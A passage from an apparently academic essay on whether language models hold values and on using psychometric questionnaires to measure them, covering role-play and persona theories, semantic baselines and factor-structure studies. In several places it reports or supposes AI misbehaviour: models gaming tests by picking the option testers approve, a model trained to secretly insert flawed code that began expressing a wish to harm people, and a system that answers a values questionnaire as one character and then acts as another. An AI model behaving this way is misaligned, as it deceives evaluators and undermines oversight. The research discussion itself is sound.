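Values also relate to behaviour differently from feelings. Birch describes a robot patient at Imperial College London that shows a pained face when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The robot only has to register pressure and produce a programmed expression, and Birch sees no reason to think it feels anything. A pained face is only a sign of pain, but giving up control is at least part of placing little value on power. Similarly, an oil company that really closed its wells would not be greenwashing, whatever its motives.

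Gaming can still mislead a researcher about a model's choices, because nobody sees all of them. A model might choose well only when it can tell which option the tester approves of. *Scientific American* reports on a study that, instead of asking models about their feelings, borrowed from an experiment that measured how much pain made hermit crabs leave their shells. A model can still game a trade-off in text when it is used to test for sentience. Trade-offs are better suited to testing values, since a person's values are priorities and show most clearly when two of them conflict.

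### When stable conduct is enough

Whether the model with one character has values depends partly on what a value is. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses dispositionalism, the view that to desire something is to have a suitable set of dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. In Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to do what would help make it happen if one's beliefs were correct. This definition includes no condition on how the disposition arose or what the agent is made of.

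Narrow dispositionalism defines a desire by tendencies to behave in certain ways and to form other mental states. Wide dispositionalism also includes tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as disappointment when the desire isn't satisfied. On the narrow view, the model with one character desires to follow the rules. On the wide view it might not, and the mimicry argument about consciousness applies in full. The narrow view is enough for a developer who needs to predict how a model will manage a company's accounts. The wide view matters more for whether frustrating the model's desires could harm it.

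To have a value in Schwartz's sense, a model would have to make similar trade-offs in many different situations. Having a desire or refusing to break one particular rule would not be enough.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) extends the reply to sceptics by arguing that if a mimic matched a conscious being on every empirical measure, it would be inconsistent to judge the two differently on the basis of that performance. The paper concedes that other explanations, such as a very sophisticated simulation without consciousness, may seem just as simple to people with different background assumptions. The argument is almost trivial for values on the narrow view, because a system that would choose as an honest person would in every possible situation has the disposition to be honest. However, matching people on a questionnaire is very far from matching them on every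 measure.

The more practical objection is that models may not be stable enough to have dispositions of this kind. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds it useful to treat a system as a rational agent with whatever beliefs and desires fit its behaviour, but warns that models' beliefs depend on context far more than those of people or animals. It also warns that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. For example, given a prompt in which nobody is checking the accounts, a model might continue it as a story about embezzlement.

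A model can have a value and still vary in its behavior, as honest people do when they bluff at poker. But if its choices reversed with every change of framing, dispositionalism would imply that it lacked the value, however human its ratings looked. Dispositionalism therefore allows a mimic to have values, but it doesn't make questionnaires good evidence of them. Showing that a mimic has a value requires evidence about its conduct.

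Chalmers attributes only "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires" to the virtual entity in a single conversation. On his account, a tendency that recurs across thousands of conversations would have to belong to something that lasts longer, perhaps the character a developer has trained the model to play by default.

### The performer and the character

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot is best understood as playing a character, with no authentic voice underneath. The paper compares it to an improviser rather than a scripted actor, because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. The paper's example is the game of 20 questions, where a person answering would pick an object at the start and stick to it, but a chatbot makes up each answer to fit the previous ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates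 that reply, it may name a different object that also fits.

In their terms, the underlying program is a simulator and the characters are simulacra. They hold that the simulator has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, even though its characters can appear to have them. On this view, the answers to a values questionnaire describe whichever character gives them.

Shanahan and colleagues also suggest a way to distinguish kinds of false statement, which would work for self-reports too. If a chatbot is making something up, regenerating the answer produces very different versions. If it is playing an honest character who has the facts wrong, the answer stays much the same. A deceptive character may also give a consistent answer within one context, but has to change it for different listeners. In their example, a car dealer lies about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and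 about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. Someone who plays both buyers can catch the dealer. A researcher could tell a model in one conversation that the reader admires ambition, and in another that the reader distrusts it. If the model's ratings of power changed to match the reader's taste, they would most likely come from seeking approval.

A model's conduct is no less important on the role-play view. Shanahan and colleagues point out that if a chatbot can use email or a bank account, what it does in character has real effects, and the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot". They wrote mainly about base models and said it was unclear how far the view applies after further training.

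Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, extend this idea to tuned models in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their account, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They think it is risky to attribute values to the underlying model but reasonable to attribute them to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a novel. On this view, the Assistant's traits help predict what the system will do.

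Part of their evidence is that models trained to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training requests explicitly asked for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that secretly adding flaws suggests a malicious character, while adding them on request suggests an obedient one. Recall and wording can't easily explain the difference, because the code was essentially the same in both cases. They also cite experiments in which changing internal representations of traits changed the Assistant's behaviour, as simulation predicts.

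Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences can affect text outside its own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user was about to flip a coin to decide between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, so the Assistant wasn't speaking. It gave "heads" an 88% probability and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks, half of which swapped heads and tails, the model favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The base model it was trained from typically gave each side about 50%.

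This is consistent with a value that causally influences the model's output in more than one role, but Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The whole system may have acquired the Assistant's preferences, the Assistant's traits may carry over into other text, or the model may have learned to write stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

They are also unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything the system does. At one extreme, the underlying model is like a neutral simulation program, and all the goals belong to the characters. At the other, the model has its own goals and only performs the Assistant, like an actor who uses the role of Hamlet to campaign for higher pay for actors. In that case, knowing the Assistant's values would not be enough to predict how the system will act.

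Even without hidden goals, the character that answers a question may not be the one that acts. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The system would be misleading, although neither character lies. Similarly, a model could answer a values questionnaire as a character who really has little interest in power, then manage a company's accounts as a different character.

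## How much human structure is already in the wording

A model that rates similar sentences similarly will reproduce some of the pattern in human answers. Researchers can estimate how much by comparing the meanings of the questionnaire items, without collecting answers from people or chatbots. Psychologists were doing this with questionnaires for people years before ChatGPT.

### The semantic theory of survey response

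Someone who strongly agrees that "Today is Monday" will also strongly agree that "Tomorrow is Tuesday". If many people rated both statements on different days, the ratings would correlate almost perfectly, but we would learn nothing about the respondents from the correlation. *Predicting Survey Responses* (Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues, 2014) uses this example to introduce the semantic theory of survey response, which holds that correlations between survey items largely follow from overlaps in what the items mean. Most overlaps are looser. For example, an employee who agrees with "I like to work here" will probably agree with "I do not want to quit this job".

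To test the theory, Arnulf and colleagues used two programs that score how similar two texts are in meaning. One, latent semantic analysis, learns from which words appear in the same documents, here American newspapers, business magazines and press releases. It can give "doctors operate on patients" and "physicians do surgery" a similarity of 0.80, although the sentences share no words. The researchers then checked how well the similarity of each pair of items predicted the correlation between Norwegians' answers to those two items. In the table, 100% would mean that similarity predicted every correlation exactly.

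| Respondents | Subject of the questionnaires | Variance in correlations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1,649 employees of a financial company | Leadership | 79% |
| 255 employees of a government research agency | Leadership, motivation, work outcomes | 53% |
| 981 employees of the Norwegian armed forces | Leadership, commitment, work outcomes | 47% |
| 5,332 business students | Big Five personality | 0.4% |

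The 79% figure somewhat overstates how much the wording explains. Both programs are bad at recognising opposites and score "It is raining" and "It is not raining" as very similar. For the leadership questionnaire, the researchers therefore used leadership theory to decide which pairs should correlate negatively, and got 255 of the 264 negative pairs right. They also fitted the prediction formula to the same correlations they then used it to explain.

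Arnulf and colleagues had expected the personality test to be an exception, because designers of such tests choose items with varied content. Their programs were probably also too crude. In *semanticfa*, Yanitski and Westbury (2026) applied a much newer program to 50 Big Five items and compared the results with the answers of 874,434 people. The similarity of two items correlated 0.46 with how similarly people answered them, or about 21% of the variance. The two studies used different questionnaires, so the better program may not account for the whole improvement.

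### From 57 sentences to a circle

The PVQ-RR, the 57-item values questionnaire behind Schwartz's circle, is a harder test because the circle depends on negative correlations between opposed values. In *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the circle from the wording of the items alone.

They used embedding models, which are language models that convert a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, instead of writing a reply. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The procedure had five steps:

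1. Embed each of the 57 items, averaging the male and female versions.
2. Average all 57 lists and subtract the result from each item's list.
3. Average the three lists that belong to each value, which leaves 19 lists.
4. Correlate every value with every other, which gives 171 correlations.
5. Turn the correlations into a two-dimensional map and rotate it to fit the human map.

In a human sample, each item has one rating from each respondent. Here, each item has a list of numbers, and each position in the list takes the place of a respondent. The best model's lists had 4,096 positions.

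The second step is needed because the raw lists are all alike. Every item is an English sentence about what is important to somebody, and this shared content swamps the differences. Take the four portraits from the earlier correlation table, with invented lists of three numbers:

| Item | Raw list | After subtracting the average (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Good time | 5, 2, 1 | 0, 2, 1 |
| Excitement | 5, 2, −1 | 0, 2, −1 |
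| Never annoy | 5, −2, 1 | 0, −2, 1 |
| Obey rules | 5, −2, −1 | 0, −2, −1 |

The cosine measures how similar two lists are. It is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the position-by-position products divided by the product of the lists' vector lengths. For the raw lists of "good time" and "excitement" this is (25 + 4 − 1)/30, or 0.93. "Good time" and "obey rules" have a lower but still clearly positive cosine of 0.67. After the subtraction, the first pair has a cosine of 3/5, or 0.6, and the second has −5/5, or −1. Pellert and colleagues used correlations instead of cosines, but the subtraction works the same way.

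This is the same arithmetic as centring a person's ratings, and it makes some negative numbers inevitable. If the adjusted lists for *n* items have equal vector lengths, the cosines between them must average −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1/3 in the example. Even four items that were all about having fun would produce some negative cosines. A negative cosine therefore means only that two items are less alike than usual for this questionnaire. The useful evidence is whether the negative pairs are the same ones as in people.

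Much of the human structure is already in the wording. The 171 correlations between values from the embeddings correlated 0.74 with the human ones, which came from the 49 cultural groups studied by Schwartz and Cieciuch, so the two sets share about 55% of their variance. The map of values made from the embeddings was roughly circular, with power opposite universalism. Pellert and colleagues compared the positions of the values on this map and the human one with a congruence coefficient, for which 1 is a perfect match, and found 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other. By the convention they cite, similarity is fair from 0.85 upwards, so the second axis falls slightly short. Random positions rotated in the same way matched the human map this well less than once in a thousand tries.

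The three items for each value were also internally consistent. Psychologists measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which for three items with equal variances is 3*r*/(1 + 2*r*), where *r* is the average correlation between them. Mean alpha was 0.77 for the embeddings and 0.70 for people, equivalent to average correlations of about 0.53 and 0.44. Lists of random numbers gave −0.05, about what the subtraction alone would produce. Items can evidently have high internal consistency without anyone answering them.

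These are the results for the best of five embedding models. On the two axes, Google's model reached 0.72 and 0.78, while a small model that other researchers had trained specifically on personality items reached only 0.53 and 0.26. Choosing the best model by its agreement with human data makes the method look slightly better than it is. But that model was also the top open model in a public ranking of text similarity, so it probably did well because it represents meaning better.

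### What a match has to beat

The wording baseline is the structural match obtained from the meaning of the items alone, with no respondent. Suppose a chatbot completes the PVQ-RR as 300 personas, and its correlations agree with the human ones at 0.74. An embedding model gets the same figure without rating anything or making any choices, so the match can't show that the chatbot has a disposition.

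The baseline has to use the same questionnaire, human data and statistic as the match it is compared with. For example, a congruence of 0.88 can't be compared with the summed squared distances that Rozen and colleagues report. The choice of embedding model also matters, since any chatbot could look good next to the weakest of the five.

Baselines of this kind are also less reliable for questionnaires with reversed items. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, items worded as opposites on the same trait had an average similarity of 0.58, compared with 0.57 for items on different traits. The embeddings were therefore almost no help in predicting that people would answer the opposites in opposite ways. A chatbot that agreed with "I am the life of the party" and disagreed with "I don't talk a lot" would beat this baseline just by treating the two statements as opposites. The PVQ-RR largely avoids the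 problem because it has no reversed items.

### Does this discredit questionnaires for people?

If wording explains so much of the structure in people's answers, the same argument seems to count against human questionnaires. Some psychologists largely accept this. Arnulf, Olsson and Nimon (2024), in *Measuring the menu, not the food*, review studies that predict people's answers from the text of the items. They conclude that the relationships researchers find between variables often come from what the items mean and are fixed before anyone responds.

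However, wording fixes the relations between answers much more than the answers themselves. *Culture Blind Leadership Research*, which applies the semantic theory to surveys from different countries, explicitly does not claim to predict how high people score. The meanings of the two sentences guarantee that anyone who thinks today is Monday will think tomorrow is Tuesday, but they don't determine whether today is Monday. Similarly, a woman's rating of the rule-obeying portrait can be informative about her even if wording completely determines how that rating correlates with the others. The semantic findings undermine the use of structure as evidence that scores are valid, for people as much as for models.

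Evidence of validity then has to come from outside the questionnaire, and some exists for people. In *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, Schwartz, Demirutku and colleagues studied 6,059 people in ten countries and found that each of the 19 values had a distinct pattern of correlations with external variables.

This reply is weaker when the external variables are also ratings. In Arnulf and colleagues' research-agency sample, separate questionnaires measured leadership, motivation and work effort, yet similarity of meaning still predicted the order of the correlations between them (rank correlation 0.90). Records of what people actually did are much better evidence, because shared wording can't produce a correlation between a rating and an observed action. Psychologists have had decades to collect such records, but far fewer exist for models, and they don't always support the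 models' self-reports, as in Contreras's study of caution.

### The other 45%

A chatbot might still reproduce the part of the human structure that wording doesn't explain. To find out, a researcher could predict the 171 human correlations from the embeddings and keep the errors, do the same for the chatbot's correlations, and correlate the two sets of errors. The result is a partial correlation:

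(*r*<sub>HM</sub> − *r*<sub>HW</sub> × *r*<sub>MW</sub>) / √((1 − *r*<sub>HW</sub>²)(1 − *r*<sub>MW</sub>²))

Here H stands for the human correlations, M for the model's and W for those from wording, so *r*<sub>HW</sub> is 0.74. Suppose two chatbots both match people at 0.70 (invented numbers). The first follows the wording closely, with *r*<sub>MW</sub> at 0.90, and its partial correlation is only 0.12. The second follows it loosely, at 0.60, and its partial correlation is 0.48. Both total matches fall below the baseline of 0.74, but the second chatbot reproduces a good deal of human structure that the embeddings miss. Comparing total matches is therefore only a first check. The answers of a chatbot that fails it may still reflect more than wording, though the total match is not evidence of this.

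Items that people answer alike for reasons unrelated to meaning would be particularly useful in such a test, because similar phrasing can't explain a match between a model's answers and people's. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptoms, in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the wording. These symptoms probably occur together because of how bodies work.

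Some of the 45% is probably error in the human data, so a chatbot shouldn't be expected to match all of it. Pellert and colleagues mention measurement error and response styles, such as a habit of choosing high ratings. Three items measure a value only roughly, which weakens correlations. The observed correlation is approximately the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Humility has a reliability of just 0.47 in people. If it truly correlated at 0.50 with a value whose reliability is 0.70, researchers would observe about 0.29. Two values with reliabilities of 0.80 and the same true correlation would show 0.40, and the difference would come entirely from reliability.

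More of the 45% may reflect the limits of the embedding model, which makes a chatbot's success harder to interpret. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, trained a general embedding model further in two stages. The first stage used about 570,000 pairs of sentences to make the vectors for contradictory sentences point in opposite directions. The second used 74,339 correlations between items in real surveys. They tested the resulting model, SurveyBot3000, on 246 items that were not in the survey data, and made their predictions before collecting people's answers.

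Across 30,135 pairs of items, SurveyBot3000's predictions correlated 0.59 with the human correlations after adjustment for sampling error, compared with 0.33 for the original model. For whole scales, where the quirks of single items partly cancel out, the correlation was 0.84. SurveyBot3000 still made some errors with opposites, predicting positive correlations for 67% of item pairs when only 59% were positive.

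SurveyBot3000 only places sentences in a space and has no attitudes or personality. It still beat a general embedding model by a wide margin because it had learned from data about people. A chatbot could learn similar things from ordinary text. *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025) points out that people who know a few of someone's views can usually infer many of the others, and human writing is full of such inferences. Beating the wording baseline would therefore show that a chatbot had learned more about people than the embeddings capture. It would not show whether the chatbot also has human-like dispositions, since it could succeed either by having them or by simulating them.

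How much is left to test also depends on the subject. Hommel and Arslan's predictions correlated 0.75 with the human results within occupational psychology, but only 0.34 within social attitudes. Part of the difference arises because attitude items correlate weakly with one another, which leaves less to predict.

### Memorised questionnaires

A chatbot may also have read the questionnaire during training. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models for this on four well-known questionnaires, including the PVQ-40, an older 40-item relative of the PVQ-RR. They gave each model the questionnaire's name and an item number and asked for the exact text. They also asked it to fill in a missing keyword, to name the value an item measures, and to pick the answer that would produce a requested score. The results for the PVQ-40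 were:

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of recalled text to the real item | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.41 for a general definition of the value |
| Keyword filled in correctly | 57% | 88% | 41% for a model near the bottom of the group |
| Item matched to its value (0 to 1) | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.10 for guessing |
| Distance from the requested score, in points | 0.35 | 0.01 | 2.17 for guessing |

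Han and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire is strongly contaminated, but the first row doesn't support this for the typical model. When that model tried to recall the items, its attempts were no closer to the real text than a textbook definition of the value. GPT-5 did better, but its attempts at the PVQ-40 still averaged only 2.8 when another model graded them from 1 (highly dissimilar) to 6 (highly similar). It averaged 5.7 on a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, so it had evidently memorised most of those items. Contamination is therefore a more serious worry for the Big Five than for Schwartz's values, at least in these models.

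The third row is weak evidence of memorisation, because an item's value is often clear from its wording. The last row shows that models can produce nearly any profile on request. But the prompt named both the value and the target score, so the result doesn't show that models adjust their answers without being asked.

To reproduce the human structure by recall, a model would need to have memorised how people typically answer or which items correlate. None of these tasks tests for either. A model could have memorised every item and still have to work out the pattern from the wording.

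The wording baseline may be contaminated. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that the PVQ-RR is freely available online and that their embedding models may have been trained on it. They doubt that this matters much, partly because they gave the models no information about what they were trying to reconstruct. But a model trained on pages that list items for the same value together might place those items close together without that information. If so, 0.74 overestimates what meaning alone provides, though it is still a fair standard for a chatbot that may have been trained on the same pages.

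Newly written items would solve the problem of recall for both embedding models and chatbots, but their wording could still reveal which trait they measure. Researchers have therefore also tried rewriting items to hide the trait.

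## Where models match the human structure and where they do not

Some researchers have found almost exactly the human pattern in models' answers, and others have found nothing like it, often using similar questionnaires and models. Much of the disagreement comes from whether they counted a single run of a model, a persona, or a whole model as one respondent.

A person has the same traits when answering item 1 and item 60, so those traits can make the answers vary together. A study of language models needs something equivalent that differs between respondents but stays the same across items. Without it, the human pattern of answers can't appear, regardless of the model.

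### Repeated runs of one model

Suppose a researcher asks a model each item in a separate call, always with the same prompt, and repeats the whole questionnaire 1,000 times. The runs differ only by chance, and the chance variation in each call is independent of the others, so the expected correlation between any two items is zero. This would be true whether the model had strong values or none.

A model's answers to different items can be correlated only if it sees its earlier answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation* (Münker, 2025) ran a 32-item questionnaire 1,000 times on each of six open models, showing the model its previous five answers with each item. The questionnaire measures four styles of humour, such as joking with friends and teasing people about their mistakes. The paper compared the 496 correlations between items with those of 1,071 people, on a scale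 where 1 is a perfect match. The six models scored between −0.07 and 0.16, averaging 0.05. Random groups of 100 people matched each other at 0.82 on average.

Münker concludes that models represent psychological constructs very differently from people. But the questionnaire cycles through the four humour styles in a fixed order, so a window of five answers contains exactly one earlier item of the same style. Suppose a model keeps each answer consistent with that one item, and neighbouring items of a style correlate at 0.6 (an invented number). If nothing else links them, items two steps apart correlate at 0.36, and the first and last of a style's eight items at 0.6⁷, or about 0.03. Even a model that represented humour styles exactly as people do would therefore score badly.

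Peereboom and colleagues avoided this problem by putting all the items in one prompt, so a model could in principle have answered as the same character throughout. Evidently neither of the two GPT models they could analyse did. In both, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, which suggests that the models were responding to the phrasing. They also used a questionnaire on dark personality traits, published after these two models' training data ended. Honesty and humility correlated with one of these traits, a form of psychopathy, at −0.57 in people, −0.24 in GPT-4 and +0.41 in GPT-3.5. Peereboom and colleagues point out that someone who looked only at total scores might have taken GPT-4's negative correlation as evidence of validity, although the answers behind it had no sensible factor structure.

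These results are evidence against the idea that a plain prompt makes such models draw a new, human-like character on every run. They provide little evidence about the default assistant, because any firm disposition it had would be the same in every run.

### One model answering as many personas

Personas solve the problem of variation, because each respondent has a different description in the prompt, and that description applies to every item. Rozen and colleagues compared four kinds of persona with a plain prompt. The table shows the misfit between each model's map of the 19 values and the map from 53,472 people, where 0 is a perfect match. The averages cover six models at two temperature settings, except for one or two combinations that gave no usable result.

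| Prompt | Average misfit | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Plain questionnaire | 0.70 | 0.42–0.92 |
| Age, gender, occupation and hobby | 0.40 | 0.15–0.75 |
| Title and surname | 0.39 | 0.12–0.71 |
| Character sketch written by the model | 0.36 | 0.22–0.58 |
| One named value | 0.15 | 0.10–0.23 |

With the plain prompt, the models either gave nearly the same answers in every run or, within a single run, gave different ratings to items that measure the same value. Rozen and colleagues conclude that the models can't be treated as individuals with coherent priorities. When the prompt named one value, every model's answers came close to the human circle.

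They also looked at why this works. When the prompt names a value, the model rates that value highest, its neighbours on the circle nearly as high, and the values opposite it lowest. Averaged over all the named values, the ratings follow roughly a sine curve in every model except Gemma 2 9B. A simplified version with four values a quarter-turn apart shows what follows from this (invented scores, after centring):

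| Value named in the prompt | Stimulation | Achievement | Security | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stimulation | +2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Achievement | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Security | −2 | 0 | +2 | 0 |
| Benevolence | 0 | −2 | 0 | +2 |

Stimulation and security correlate at −1 across these four personas, and stimulation and achievement at 0. More generally, two values at positions *θ*₁ and *θ*₂ on the circle correlate at cos(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) if the named values are spread evenly around the circle and each score is *A* cos(*θ* − *a*), where *θ* is the position of the value being scored and *a* is the position of the named value. Values 30 degrees apart correlate at 0.87 and values 60 degrees apart at 0.5. Correlations that depend on angle in this way produce a circular map.

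So to reproduce the whole circle, a model only has to judge how much a person who cares about one thing probably cares about another, because the researchers' prompts named values from all around the circle. The model might make these judgements by comparing the meaning of each portrait with the phrase in the prompt, and the wording baseline suggests that this comparison would reproduce much of the circle.

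*Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) repeated the exercise with seven models and more than five million questions. It used an older 40-item questionnaire that measures ten values, and prompts such as "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power", followed by a short description of the value. Similarity scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.88. The paper's tables label these scores as correlations, but each is 1 minus the misfit left after fitting the model's map to the human one. Prompts that named a value had similar scores in the earlier study, though the two questionnaires differ. Larger models did not reliably score higher.

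The mix of personas also affected the score. According to research that Yehudai and colleagues cite, up to 53% of people have no single dominant value. When the model answered without a value prompt for that share of the population, the average score rose to 0.83, from 0.79 for an equal mix of the ten values. The gain was small, but it appeared in all seven models.

Yehudai and colleagues also gave the personas five more tests, on subjects such as everyday behaviour, helping others and giving money to charity, to check whether their values related to their other answers as they do in people. The correlations between values and these answers agreed with the human ones at 0.59 on average. In another condition, the researchers replaced the description of the value with a values questionnaire that a persona had already filled in. Agreement fell to 0.42, but the models had evidently inferred something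 about the persona from 40 ratings. All of these tests were text, and the answers had no consequences for the model.

A good psychologist could pass the same tests. If she completed 300 questionnaires as 300 different people, knowing one thing that each of them cared about, her answers would probably form the circle too. They would be good evidence that she understands people, but almost no evidence about her own values. The same is true of a model's answers, unless the persona's values also drive the model's choices, which a questionnaire can't show.

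A model can reproduce the average importance people give to each value without reproducing how the values vary together. Gemini Pro ranked the 19 values in roughly the human order of importance, with a rank correlation of about 0.8, when the prompt included only a title and surname and the temperature was zero. But its misfit on the correlations between values was 0.71. A study that compares only average scores could therefore report a close match to people when the structure is mostly missing.

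Personas don't always produce the human structure. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, each answering as 100 personas. No model's answers formed five clean clusters of items, and only GPT-4 showed much sign of treating reversed items as opposites. On a common index of how well the five-factor model fits, where 0.95 is acceptable, GPT-4 scored between 0.53 and 0.58 and the others no higher than 0.36. Human answers to a similar questionnaire scored only 0.71, so part of the problem lies with the five-factor model itself. GPT-4's internal consistency was still at least 0.90, so high internal consistency is weak evidence that a model's answers have the human structure.

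The personas probably explain some of this failure. One is a vegan who works in marketing, does yoga every day and meditates. Such a person could be anxious or calm, tidy or messy, so the description gives little basis for changing most of the model's ratings. Rozen and colleagues, by contrast, named what they were measuring. The models that failed were also older, and in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* exploratory factor analyses gave better results for larger and tuned models.

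### Whole models as respondents

A third option is to treat each model as one respondent in its default character. A model's weights are the same in every call, so stable differences between models can appear without a prompt to create them, even when each item comes in a separate conversation. This design is the most informative of the three about the assistant that people use.

Sühr and colleagues first checked whether the three models responded to the content of the items, which were rated from 1 to 5. They flipped the ratings for reversed items by subtracting them from 6, then subtracted the average of these flipped ratings from the average for ordinary items. A respondent who gives a 4 to both being extraverted and being introverted scores 4 − 2 = 2, while a consistent one scores about 0. The average among a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people,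 and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5.

Meyer and colleagues, who found a positive correlation between ordinary and reversed items across 56 models, worked out what it means. If a respondent has trait level *θ* and a preference *b* for one end of the scale, and the midpoint is *m*, then:

- the average rating on ordinary items is *θ* + *b*;
- the average rating on reversed items is 2*m* − *θ* + *b*.

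Across respondents, the covariance of the two averages is the variance of *b* minus the variance of *θ*, so it is positive when respondents differ more in *b* than in the trait.

If all 56 models were equally and genuinely agreeable, the variance of *θ* would be zero and the covariance would still be positive. A positive covariance therefore doesn't show that the models lack the trait. Such uniformity is a serious possibility because developers train their assistants towards much the same character. But subtracting the two averages removes *b* and gives an estimate of each model's trait level, and these estimates cluster near the midpoint for all five traits. If the models were uniformly agreeable, their estimates for agreeableness would cluster near the top.

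The same bias can make a questionnaire look reliable. Across 29 personality and risk measures, the share of reversed items correlated −0.95 with how consistently models answered, compared with −0.41 for people. Cronbach's alpha reached 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all the items pointed the same way, but consistency fell to around zero when about half were reversed. Many of the models were small, and the problem is smaller in better models. The ten proprietary models had about half the average bias of the open ones (0.23 against 0.48), though still more than the average person (0.09). *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) also criticises Big Five testing of models on psychometric grounds.

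### One dimension behind 45 questionnaires

If models don't differ along human traits, they may differ in some other regular way. For example, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* found a single dimension along which 50 models differed in their answers to 45 questionnaires, on subjects ranging from anxiety and empathy to religion and conspiracy theories. Each call to a model contained one item, and the main prompt didn't specify who was answering.

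The researchers reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, weighting the items by the main way in which models' answers differed. They then applied principal component analysis to the table of 50 models by 45 scores to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. This first component captured 47.1% of the variance, and the second captured 12.0%. If the 45 scores were unrelated, the first component would capture only about 8%. Of the 45 scores, 32 had a correlation with the first component above 0.5 or below −0.5.

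Three kinds of evidence link the component to claims of inner experience. The first is that models that scored high on it agreed more with items close in meaning to words such as dizziness, trembling and grief, although this closeness in meaning predicted only about 7% of the differences between items.

The second comes from changing the prompt. When the researchers asked the same models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed with one another much less on some items, including ones about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, as would be expected if they had disagreed about whether to claim such experiences for themselves. A score that gave these items the most weight correlated 0.86 with the component.

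Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. In a regression on all six, items about inner life tended toward the high end of the component (standardised coefficient 0.23), and socially desirable items tended toward the low end (−0.41). Models at the low end therefore tend to disclaim experiences and give answers that look good. Together, the six properties explained only 22% of the differences between items.

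Models from the same company can score very differently on this component, so company policy alone doesn't explain the scores. GPT-5.4-Pro had the lowest score of all, −10.3, while GPT-5.4 scored 1.4. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −7.5 and its Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.5.

The 47.1% figure refers to one summary score per questionnaire. The researchers had already dropped all other differences between models within each questionnaire, so the figure is not a share of the variance in the raw answers. Some scores also rest on very little data. Only two models answered every item in one questionnaire about coping with stress.

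A preference for high numbers, like the one Meyer and colleagues describe, could also create a component that runs through many questionnaires. It may contribute to this component but can't fully explain it, because it would push the answers to nearly all items in the same direction. Here, agreeing that one's emotions feel overwhelming went with the high end of the component, while agreeing with items about impulsivity and loneliness went with the low end.

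This makes the questionnaires' titles misleading. The scores for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions each had an absolute correlation of at least 0.93 with the component. Training a model to stop claiming feelings could therefore shift all three scores at once, and a researcher who compared them before and after might report three changes in personality. The questionnaires do pick up the tendency to disclaim feelings, which may well be a stable disposition of the model, but none of them was written to measure it.

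### Could models have a structure of their own?

A defender of the measurement reading can accept all these failures and reply that models' dispositions are organised differently from ours. Human questionnaires would then fail because they ask about the wrong things. For example, they might ask about liking parties, where few people would expect models to vary, and leave out how readily a model refuses requests, which might well vary.

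One way to test the reply is to build a set of values from what models write. Psychologists found the Big Five partly by analysing the words people use to describe one another, on the theory that a language develops words for the differences that matter. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar idea to models. A language model picks out statements that express values and names the value behind each, and a statistical analysis groups these values into five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. In the paper's tests, these factors predicted the safety of models better than Schwartz's values did.

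That supports the reply, because safety is outside the value system. It is also plausible that a factor for following rules would predict a chatbot's conduct better than one for hedonism. However, the values still come from what models write, and a model can write about responsibility without acting responsibly. The language model used to identify the values may also share the blind spots of the models that wrote the text.

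Contreras tested the reply in another way, using the questionnaire on models' own behaviour mentioned earlier, and found some evidence of such a shared bias. Twenty-five models rated 300 items, 30 times each, and their answers produced five factors: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The factors were nearly identical in two halves of the data (at least 0.957, where 1 is a perfect match) and mostly remained when Contreras removed any one developer's models. They didn't correspond to the Big Five. By the usual internal standards, this is a good questionnaire that measures a structure of the models' own.

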